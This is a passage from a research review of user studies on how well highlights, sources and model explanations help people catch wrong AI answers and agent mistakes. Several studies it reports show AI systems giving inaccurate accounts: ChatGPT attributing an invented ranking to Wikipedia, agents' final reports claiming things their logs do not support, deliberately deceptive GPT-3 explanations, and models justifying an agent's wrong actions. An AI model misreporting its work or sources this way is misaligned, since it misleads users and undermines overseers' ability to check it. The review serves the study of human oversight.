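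None of these experiments found that attribution highlights alone reduced over-reliance on cases that people struggled to judge without help. Any reduction occurred on cases where people could already recognize the right answer. Highlights could still be useful in a job with thousands of easy decisions, where the danger is that a tired reviewer stops reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest clear-cut content moderation as an example. But these experiments were too short to test whether highlights keep a tired reviewer alert.

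### Error rates, rewards and numbers of cases

Most of the experimenters used a higher share of wrong predictions than a good working system would make, because otherwise they would have had too few to study. The rewards for right answers were also small.

| Experiment | Wrong predictions per person | Extra pay for each right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | About 3 of 20 | 2 cents |
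| Carton and colleagues, toxic comments | About 30 of 48 | 5 cents |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer and book reviews | 8 of 50 | 5 cents, plus up to $1 for a high score |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | 3 of 15 | None in the first experiment |
| Zhang and colleagues, biographies | 5 of 19 | 1 penny |
| Valerie Chen and colleagues, incomes and biographies | 6 of 16 | None |

Frequent errors probably make people more careful. In the invented maze example, tracing the path was worthwhile because it cost 5 cents and had an expected gain of 10. If the model were right 98% of the time, the expected gain would fall to 1 cent and the same person would stop checking. Carton and colleagues suspect that their participants were more skeptical than they would have been with typical comments, on which the model was right 86% of the time. Experiments with many errors may therefore underestimate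 how much people over-rely on a more accurate system.

Low stakes could bias the results the other way. A moderator or doctor whose mistake could harm someone has more reason to check than a worker who may lose a few cents, and higher rewards reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment. But professionals also have deadlines and long lists of cases, so researchers can't simply adjust results from online workers to predict what professionals will do.

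The number of different wrong predictions matters as much as the number of people. A hundred people judging the same eight errors can give a precise estimate for those eight, but their judgments are much weaker evidence about the model's other errors. In Valerie Chen and colleagues' study, each percentage for wrong predictions with an explanation comes from 39 decisions by 13 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. These studies are more useful for suggesting why highlights fail than for estimating how often they fail.

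The models in these experiments are also old. Several mostly added up word weights, and current language models would make far fewer mistakes on beer reviews or short biographies. Their remaining mistakes are likely to be harder for a person to recognize, and highlights did not help in such cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

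## Experiments with quoted passages and sources for factual answers

Highlighted evidence should help more with factual questions than with beer reviews or biographies, because one sentence in an outside source can settle the answer. In the experiments below, people used quoted passages, links to sources or a model's own explanation to judge whether an answer or a claim was right.

### Wrong answers in a short passage

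*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) tested extracted evidence on questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with a Wikipedia paragraph with the system's answer highlighted. QED's explanations also mark the one sentence that contains the answer and link phrases in the question to phrases in the paragraph that refer to the same thing.

One question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*. The paragraph first names Hayao Miyazaki as the film's writer and director, then mentions that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel. If a system answered "Diana Wynne Jones", its explanation would have to link "the film" in the question to "the novel" in the paragraph, and a careful reader could see the mismatch.

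The researchers asked 354 people to judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers, about 41 answers each. Everyone knew that the system was wrong about half the time.

| What the highlights marked | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 90.4% | About 55% | 1.17 |
| Answer and its sentence | 92.4% | 52.9% | 1.36 |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 90.6% | 50.3% | 1.31 |

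Both kinds of explanation slightly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated here as d' from the acceptance rates. The linked phrases reduced over-reliance by about five points, a result unlikely to be due to chance according to Lamm and colleagues' analysis. The evidence for the marked sentence alone is weaker. Everyone could read the whole paragraph, so the highlights mainly directed attention. Even with the fullest explanation, people accepted half of the wrong answers.

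People also wrote these explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way. A real system would sometimes mark the wrong sentence or link the wrong phrases even when its answer was right.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested how much of a passage people need to judge an answer. Each of 525 online workers judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting. Accepting every answer would have earned nothing on average, whereas agreeing with the model earned people money in Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews.

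People reading on a screen judged answers more accurately with a passage of about 100 tokens than with only the sentence containing the answer. When they listened to a voice assistant, the single sentence worked better. The sentence took about 15 seconds to hear, compared with 30–40 seconds for the passage, and listeners can't skip back as readers can. Hearing the sentence also helped more than hearing how confident the model was.

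But the explanations often misled people into accepting wrong answers. The system picked each sentence because it contained the answer, so every wrong answer came with a real Wikipedia sentence containing it. The experiment probably makes the passages look more helpful than they are, because the researchers had removed questions where the answer was right but the passage didn't support it. Since no group saw the answer alone on a screen, we can't tell how much the on-screen passages changed over-reliance.

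### Reading the evidence or the model's account of it

A model's explanation can attribute an invented fact to a trusted source. Researchers gave ChatGPT ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked it to explain why it was true that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third of all time in wins. He actually ranks fifth, but ChatGPT wrote that he ranks third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia". A person given the paragraphs could look for the ranking, which someone given only ChatGPT's explanation could not do.

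The example comes from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who compared the two kinds of help in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Players of a game had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool other players, and checking each claim required at least two sentences from the encyclopedia. One group of 16 people saw only the claims. The other four groups, also of 16, saw one of these:

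- ten paragraphs that a search program had found in Wikipedia, with an average length of 188 words
- ChatGPT's verdict on the claim and a short explanation, based on the same ten paragraphs
- two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the ten paragraphs as well as ChatGPT's verdict and explanation

People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They spent about two and a half minutes on each claim with the paragraphs and one minute with the explanation. On these averages, the explanation was the better tool, since people were just as accurate with it and much faster.

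The results look different when split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, which it was for 78% of the claims.

| Help given | People correct when ChatGPT was right | People correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

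For d', agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, even in the groups that didn't see the verdict.

People who read the explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. People without help gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time, so the explanation added 14 points, and readers would have made many of these mistakes anyway. Readers also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more attention.

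Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided, and two reasons for agreeing with ChatGPT were especially common. Some people knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Others found its explanation convincing, particularly when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong.

People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can notice this contradiction without outside knowledge, but looking for contradictions doesn't help when a wrong explanation is consistent with itself.

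People given both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, which was no faster than with the paragraphs alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, people given both were right 43% of the time, not significantly different from people given either one alone. Each accuracy figure for ChatGPT's wrong verdicts comes from only about 70 judgments, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference.

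Unlike people who read only the paragraphs, people who read the explanation also saw ChatGPT's verdict. Part of the gap between 35% and 54% may therefore come from seeing a wrong verdict rather than from reading a poor account of the evidence.

### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues showed people arguments for and against a claim, hoping they would think about the evidence instead of accepting one verdict. When ChatGPT's original verdict was wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with a single explanation to 56% with explanations for both sides. When the verdict was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant.

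Because d' hardly changed, the two-sided explanations seem to have made people less ready to agree with ChatGPT rather than better at telling when it was wrong. People who saw these explanations weren't shown a verdict, so removing the verdict could have had the same effect without the second argument. People didn't do significantly better with two-sided explanations than with the Wikipedia paragraphs, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

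About 42% of the reasons people gave were based on which side sounded more convincing. Another 27% were based on both explanations reaching the same conclusion. For example, one false claim referred to "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*. ChatGPT's argument for the claim still included the fact that more than one sled existed, so readers rejected it. This clue depends on the model failing to argue for the wrong side, and newer models are probably better at such arguments. Two-sided arguments didn't help in Parrish and colleagues' earlier experiment, even though humans wrote those arguments.

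### Links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed everyone the model's answer so they could separate the effects of explanations and sources. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from an invented system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

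| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Showing people an explanation made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Showing them sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. Adding an explanation to the sources raised over-reliance from 68.2% to 76.9%.

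The negative values of d' mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a test group could answer correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible. Sources reduced this effect only slightly. Acceptance rates would be different for easier questions.

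Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. Participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and the benefit was concentrated in the cases where they did.

| When sources were available | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |
| Opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |

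Participants chose whether to click the links, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. But 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because the sources conflicted with it, so reading the sources probably explains some of the difference. Others wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources, which could increase over-reliance if the links were fake or irrelevant. In this experiment, all the links were real and relevant, and most of the information was accurate.

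Kim and colleagues also found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the question about Brazil, for example, the answer was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

The contradictions arose naturally on three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell whether one would have made people reject right answers too. Most people accepted the wrong answer even when shown the contradiction. Someone who skims the numbers won't notice that 213 is less than two thirds of 430.

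### Documents on the same screen

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduced the effort of opening a link by putting the evidence in the same window as the answer. Each of 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, and the system had got half of them wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents the system had used before choosing either to use the verdict or to "do more research".

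All participants saw the system's verdict and its level of certainty. One group also read an explanation of which parts of the documents led to the verdict. Another read an explanation of which parts raised or lowered the system's certainty, such as passages where the two documents conflicted.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the certainty score | 72.8% | 35.5% |
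| Evidence for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and d' was close to 1 in every group. Warren and colleagues therefore found no sign that these evidence-focused explanations increased over-reliance when people could also read the documents.

Participants used the documents far more than Kim and colleagues' participants used links. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The explanations may have told people enough to decide, or may have led them to skip checks they needed. The groups followed about the same share of wrong verdicts, so skipping documents did no clear harm here.

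The documents may have caused the good results, but every group had them, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People may also have over-relied less than in Kim and colleagues' experiment because of the choices they were given. They could choose "do more research" without finding the right answer or doing any research, whereas rejecting a verdict in a hospital or newsroom creates work.

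The certainty score also influenced people, even though they could read the evidence. They used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was no more common for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

Sun (2026) reprints this experiment as a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis is not a second piece of evidence.

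### Explanations without a source to check

Two other experiments tested explanations without giving people any source to compare them with. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), 406 online workers and 27 journalists rated eight news articles for truthfulness, first alone and then with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers had the system mislabel two of the articles. Some people saw only the system's rating. Others also saw either a short written explanation of the rating or highlights in the article that marked emotional language and statements worth checking.

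With the system's help, the online workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, which was better than the system's own 75%. The journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 89%. Online workers improved most with the written explanations, which brought their accuracy close to the journalists'. People had written these explanations, partly using information from outside the article, so they were better than a real system might produce. The highlights only marked words in the article, which are poor evidence of whether the article is true.

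These averages are consistent with a lot of over-reliance. The system rated six of the eight articles correctly. Even if online workers judged all six of those correctly, their 82% average means they judged at least 28% of the mislabeled articles correctly ((8 × 0.82 − 6) / 2 = 0.28), and they may have been wrong about as many as 72%. Schmitt and colleagues report that the written explanations led to blind trust in wrong ratings, especially among online workers. Journalists followed wrong ratings less often, though only eight to ten of them used each version of the system.

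In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately wrong explanations. In their preregistered experiment, 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings. The feedback was either a label alone or a label with a reason. To get the deceptive reasons for news headlines, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 complete "This is FALSE because..." for true headlines and "This is TRUE because..." for false ones.

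| Deceptive feedback | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional change from the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

About 70% of the total change came from the label alone. People moved substantially towards the wrong answer just because an AI system had given it, and the explanation moved them further.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as fake news often is. A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to change the ratings. If someone already rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. The comparison between deceptive and honest explanations was not preregistered,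 so it deserves less weight than the effect of adding an explanation to a wrong label.

The researchers separated explanations that would prove the label if they were true from those that wouldn't. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support the headline, but bad logic made no significant difference for true headlines. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking weren't significantly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, so the results apply more to well-chosen deceptions than to typical model errors.

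### Does reading the evidence account for the results?

Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 68% of wrong answers when shown sources and 83% when shown an explanation. This fits the idea that the main difference is between evidence and a model's account of it, in which case evidence should lower over-reliance even when everyone sees the same answer. People who opened the sources did better than those who didn't, as we would expect if the content mattered.

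In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers, some containing known errors, using the full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, they worked faster than with the full document and about as accurately. They also decided quickly with the explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate.

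The language model's explanation in that experiment gave people a second verdict as well as an account of the evidence. The explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment also came with a verdict, but the paragraphs did not. Danry and colleagues showed that a verdict alone can have a large effect, so neither experiment shows how much harm comes from reading an account of the evidence instead of the source.

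Evidence alone doesn't prevent over-reliance either. In Lamm and colleagues' experiment, everyone had a Wikipedia paragraph and still accepted at least half of the wrong answers. The people who opened sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted 63% of the wrong answers. To catch a wrong answer, a reader has to find the relevant sentence and notice, for example, that it concerns a novel instead of a film or gives a different number.

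The difference between showing evidence and showing the model's account explains some of the results, but it also matters whether people see a verdict and how carefully they read. An experiment could separate these factors by keeping the claims the same and varying whether people see the verdict, the passages, the model's account or some combination. It should record what they open and how long they read. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests also varying whether the evidence shown with right and wrong recommendations supports them, contradicts them or merely covers the same topic. This would show whether people respond to the content of the evidence or only to its presence.

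### Selective quotation

A quoted passage can be accurate and still mislead, because a system chooses which part to show. One of the claims in Warren and colleagues' experiment came from selective quotation. A popular image quoted a professor as saying that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate the energy used to build it. In the full quotation, this described badly placed windmills, and one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A system that showed only the part used in the image would support a false claim with an accurate quotation.

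Warren and colleagues found their participants fairly alert to explanations that didn't match the documents, but warn that people may miss such problems when the documents are longer or more complex. González and colleagues found that, on a screen, passages helped more than single sentences. Showing the text around a quotation may therefore help people catch these problems, but only if the correction is near the quotation.

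The risk is probably greater when a model reaches an answer before looking for support. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes an experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which a single open model, given documents altered to mislead it, added up to 57% of its citations after reaching an answer. Such a citation can still help a reader verify the answer, but a model looking for support may miss a sentence that contradicts the answer.

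Some citations don't support the answer at all. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested language models that research a question and write a report with sources. Of the facts for which OpenAI's models cited a source, between 39% and 59% passed a check against it, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models that cited more tended to do worse. These models are no longer the best available, but the results are a reason not to assume that sources will always be as good as those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Readers can discover the problem by opening the source, but the link may reassure those who don't.

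### Long sources

Reading everything would protect people from selective quotation, but few have the time. The ten paragraphs in Si and colleagues' experiment came to about 1,900 words per claim, and people spent an average of two and a half minutes on each. To read it all, they would have had to read about 750 words a minute, roughly three times a normal speed. They must have skimmed, helped by keywords highlighted in the text, so even the group meant to read the evidence itself depended partly on highlights to find it.

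*To Believe or Not To Believe* suggests that retrieved passages can save time without a large loss of accuracy, at least when retrieval finds the right ones. People relied on the language model's explanations even more when an answer had many parts to check, so the explanations were a particular problem for long answers.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten retrieved paragraphs contained all the sentences needed to check 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right about 80.4% of those claims but only 67.6% of the rest, and people were also less accurate when evidence was missing. ChatGPT and the reader used the same incomplete paragraphs, so a person checking ChatGPT's answer could repeat its mistake.

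People were more confident in their wrong judgments when they had the paragraphs than when they had only ChatGPT's explanations.

Claims that something didn't happen, or happened only a certain number of times, are especially hard to check from extracts. One false claim was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. ChatGPT correctly answered that the paragraphs didn't support this and listed the nine tours it had found. A participant who had both the paragraphs and this explanation saw only a couple of tours mentioned and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true. The coder checking "without complications" has the same difficulty.

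## Experiments with highlighted reasoning and agent records

A quoted passage can confirm where Einstein was born, but many answers depend on a series of steps that a reviewer also has to check. A language model may copy every number in a word problem correctly and then multiply two of them wrongly. A web agent, a program that uses websites on a person's behalf, may pick the cheapest apartment from a list for the wrong city. Researchers have tested whether highlights help people check written reasoning and records of an agent's actions.

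### Linking facts to steps

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, developed Highlighted Chain of Thought, a prompt that makes a model link this reasoning to the question:

1. The model repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts. A phrase is a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it.
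2. The model writes its reasoning and puts the same numbered tag around each phrase that refers to that fact.
3. The display turns the tags into colors, so a fact has the same color in the question and the answer.

In one problem, a fog bank takes 241 minutes to cover every 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The model divides 85 by 5 to get 17, then multiplies 17 by 241. Matching colors help a reader confirm that 85, 5 and 241 came from the question, but they don't help check the multiplication. The model gives the product as 4,100 instead of 4,097, and users in the study accepted this answer.

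### Faster checking, more errors accepted

In the user study, 63 students each judged whether ten responses were correct, with up to two minutes per response. The responses came from a pool of 60 right and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| What students saw | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' |
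|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 62.38 | 78.82% | 72.21% | 1.39 |
| Highlighted reasoning | 47.26 | 84.48% | 54.83% | 1.14 |

Highlights cut students' time by about a quarter, but over-reliance rose from 28% to 45%. Students became more willing to accept answers and somewhat worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. The d' values, which measure this ability to tell them apart, are calculated from the published averages.

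Students' results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point rise in over-reliance has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The gain of nearly 6 points on right answers has a margin of about 12, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that highlights increased over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that they improved accuracy on right answers.

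The time limit may explain part of the harm. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues counted the answer as rejected. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones, which is the pattern in the table.

### How accurate the model has to be

Let p be the share of answers that are right. From the published figures, highlights change overall accuracy, in percentage points, by:

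change = 5.66 × p − 17.38 × (1 − p)

The change is zero when p = 17.38 / (5.66 + 17.38), or about 0.75. Highlights therefore raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The next table applies the same rates to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Calculated result | Plain reasoning | Highlighted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 900) | 709 | 760 |
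| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 28 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| Reviewing time | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

Nguyen and colleagues made a similar estimate for 17 sets of test questions and found an average gain of 3.33 points. But accepting all 1,000 answers without reading them would score higher, at 90%, and reviewers catch only 55 of the 100 errors with highlights, compared with 72 without.

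The 75% figure also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful, the model has to be right about 94% of the time before highlights do more good than harm. If highlights don't really help people accept right answers, they don't improve accuracy however often the model is right, though they still save time.

Prompting models to tag the facts also makes their answers more accurate. On the same 17 sets of questions, the prompt raised the accuracy of the better of two models from 87.6% to 89.3%. But if people accepted wrong answers at the same rates as the students, they would still accept more of them with highlights, about 48 per 1,000 questions compared with 34 without. The prompt would have to remove about 38% of the model's errors to keep the number of accepted errors the same.

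The responses came from models such as Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are well out of date, so the study's rates are a poor guide to how many errors people would accept today.

### Why the errors looked convincing

The wrong answers that people accepted usually contained accurate facts. In one example, a young man has ¥90 towards a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model correctly calculates the club's share as ¥84 but doesn't subtract it, so it gives the amount he still needs as ¥330 instead of ¥246. Highlights can mark the facts the model used but not a missing step like this one.

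In another example, a passage says a football kicker made three field goals in the fourth quarter. The model highlights two of them and answers "two". The third appears later in the passage and isn't highlighted, like the sentence about numb feet in the diabetes example. Someone who reads only the highlighted text will find two field goals and agree with the model.

Nguyen and colleagues also had language models judge the responses. With highlights, some models accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers, and others accepted fewer of both. As with the students, highlights mostly changed how readily the models accepted an answer.

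### Showing one step at a time

Color can help more as part of a different display. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested four formats for showing solutions to school math problems. The 125 students in their analysis each saw ten solutions in one format, with no time limit. If they thought a solution was wrong, they had to say which step contained the error.

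| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Colored text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of these groups. But the averages limit how much of the improvement could come from rejecting more solutions. However students judged the one right solution, those with plain text must have accepted 18–29% of the wrong ones, those with colored text 10–22%, and those with the diagram 5–16%. The plain-text range overlaps with the range for colored text but not with the range for the diagram.

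On these problems, the diagram therefore reduced over-reliance. Students were also better at finding the error with it, which they couldn't do just by being suspicious. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about under-reliance. It also can't separate the effect of color from that of the other changes, which included a summary of the problem and buttons for moving between steps.

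Students may have done better than in the earlier study because they had to name the faulty step, which they couldn't do from a general impression that the numbers matched. But students who read plain text had the same task, so the task can't explain the differences between formats.

### Live evidence from a web agent

An agent's record is often much longer than a solution to a math problem. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs in which web agents took an average of 12 steps and visited five pages. Two researchers judged that about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest included failed attempts, abandoned searches and scrolling.

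Their system, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on. It opens each page as the agent left it, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched nearby Highland Park. A reviewer can see the wrong location on the page, change it and get the right list without starting again.

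Fourteen people each checked eight of an agent's answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display that showed the answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the agent's step-by-step record. Half the answers were wrong. People had five minutes per task and could use a search engine. They had to submit the correct answer rather than accept or reject the agent's.

| Result | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
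|---|---|---|
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time on tasks answered correctly | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Each percentage comes from 28 judgments, so the accuracy gains amount to two more correct answers when the agent was right and two more when it was wrong. The accuracy figures also don't give an exact over-reliance rate, because a person could reject the agent's wrong answer and then submit a different wrong one.

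People's confidence rose far more clearly than their accuracy. Some participants used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others accepted the agent's answer after confirming that it had taken the expected kinds of actions, without checking whether it had carried them out correctly. HANSEL also left out about one in seven of the pages that the researchers considered evidence, so a reviewer who trusts its selection may never see the page with the mistake.

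### A checklist that repeats the agent's mistakes

Highlights on another agent's record saved people time but didn't help them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent guessed a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of the six people noticed.

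The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text linked to screenshots and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the list may have been tested on easier ones. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process.

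In the third study, the researchers added the list to the full record and highlighted supporting text and screenshots. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new display, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the display helped. The counts below are calculated from the published results.

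| Result | Ordinary record | Highlights and list |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but felt more confident about them with the highlights. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the highlights and 271 with the other display.

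The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green check mark beside that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. People could check the website themselves, but the display suggested that someone already had.

A person's confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well they have checked. In a study of a programming agent, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separately measures how carefully people think they have checked, what they actually look at and whether they fix a hidden defect. The researchers used eye-tracking glasses and planted hidden and obvious defects in the agent's work. Future studies of highlights could use the same three measures.

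### Why the results differ

HANSEL's results look better than those for Highlighted Chain of Thought, but the difference may be partly chance. If the 28 judgments in each condition are independent, HANSEL's effect on wrong answers could be anywhere from about 18 points worse to 32 points better, which includes a loss as large as the students'.

If the contrast is real, it is most likely because the highlights let people check different things. HANSEL's pages show what the agent searched for, so the highlighted location can contradict the answer. Highlighted Chain of Thought marks facts copied from the question, which can all be correct when the answer is wrong. The check marks in the third agent study repeated the agent's claims, and they didn't help people catch more wrong answers either.

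The tasks also differed. HANSEL's users had to produce an answer, could search the web and worked with a researcher present. The students only had to choose "correct" or "incorrect", and couldn't use outside sources or scratch paper. HANSEL's comparison group already had links and a full record, so the study tested whether a better display of the evidence helps rather than whether having evidence helps.

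A better comparison would use the same agent runs for everyone and vary whether people see plain screenshots, highlighted screenshots or live pages. It would need many more wrong answers than the four in the HANSEL study. Recording rejections separately from corrections would show whether a person failed to notice an error or noticed it but couldn't fix it.

### Relying on the agent's own account

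Many people who use programming agents read only the agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That may be reasonable, since few users want to know about every file an agent opened. More worryingly, reports left out about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so a sparse report wasn't a warning sign.

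Having a language model check the report may not solve the problem. The researchers reviewed 99 claims by hand and found that the log didn't support 63 of them. The model they had used for checking had accepted 37 of those 63, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were true.

Developers also look for other evidence that the work is sound. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, some of whom treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. But tests can miss the part of the program that contains the error.

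Asking another model to explain the agent's actions has its own risk. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, built an agent that adjusts electricity generation using German demand data. They counted an action as wrong if demand then moved in the opposite direction and the agent's planner had a better option in that direction. They then asked each of three language models to explain 20 wrong actions.

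GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the mistaken action in 16 of 20 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 (95%). The models presented the mistakes as sensible choices, such as saving money or smoothing out changes in demand. The numbers in the explanations were correct, so an operator who checked them against the data would have found nothing wrong with them.

The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implied that it had a good reason. The models are also old, the researchers didn't record exactly how they picked the cases, and no operators read the explanations. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often current models would justify a mistake or how often people would believe the justification. Raval and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the data justified the action, or having the model compare the action with the next-best option, but they haven't tested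 either change.

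## Experiments with clinicians

Doctors should be better than laypeople at noticing a false explanation, because they can check it against their medical training. Researchers have tested this with primary care physicians, dermatologists, radiologists and medical students, mostly by asking them to diagnose photos or scans with an AI system's help.

### Skin diagnoses with four kinds of display

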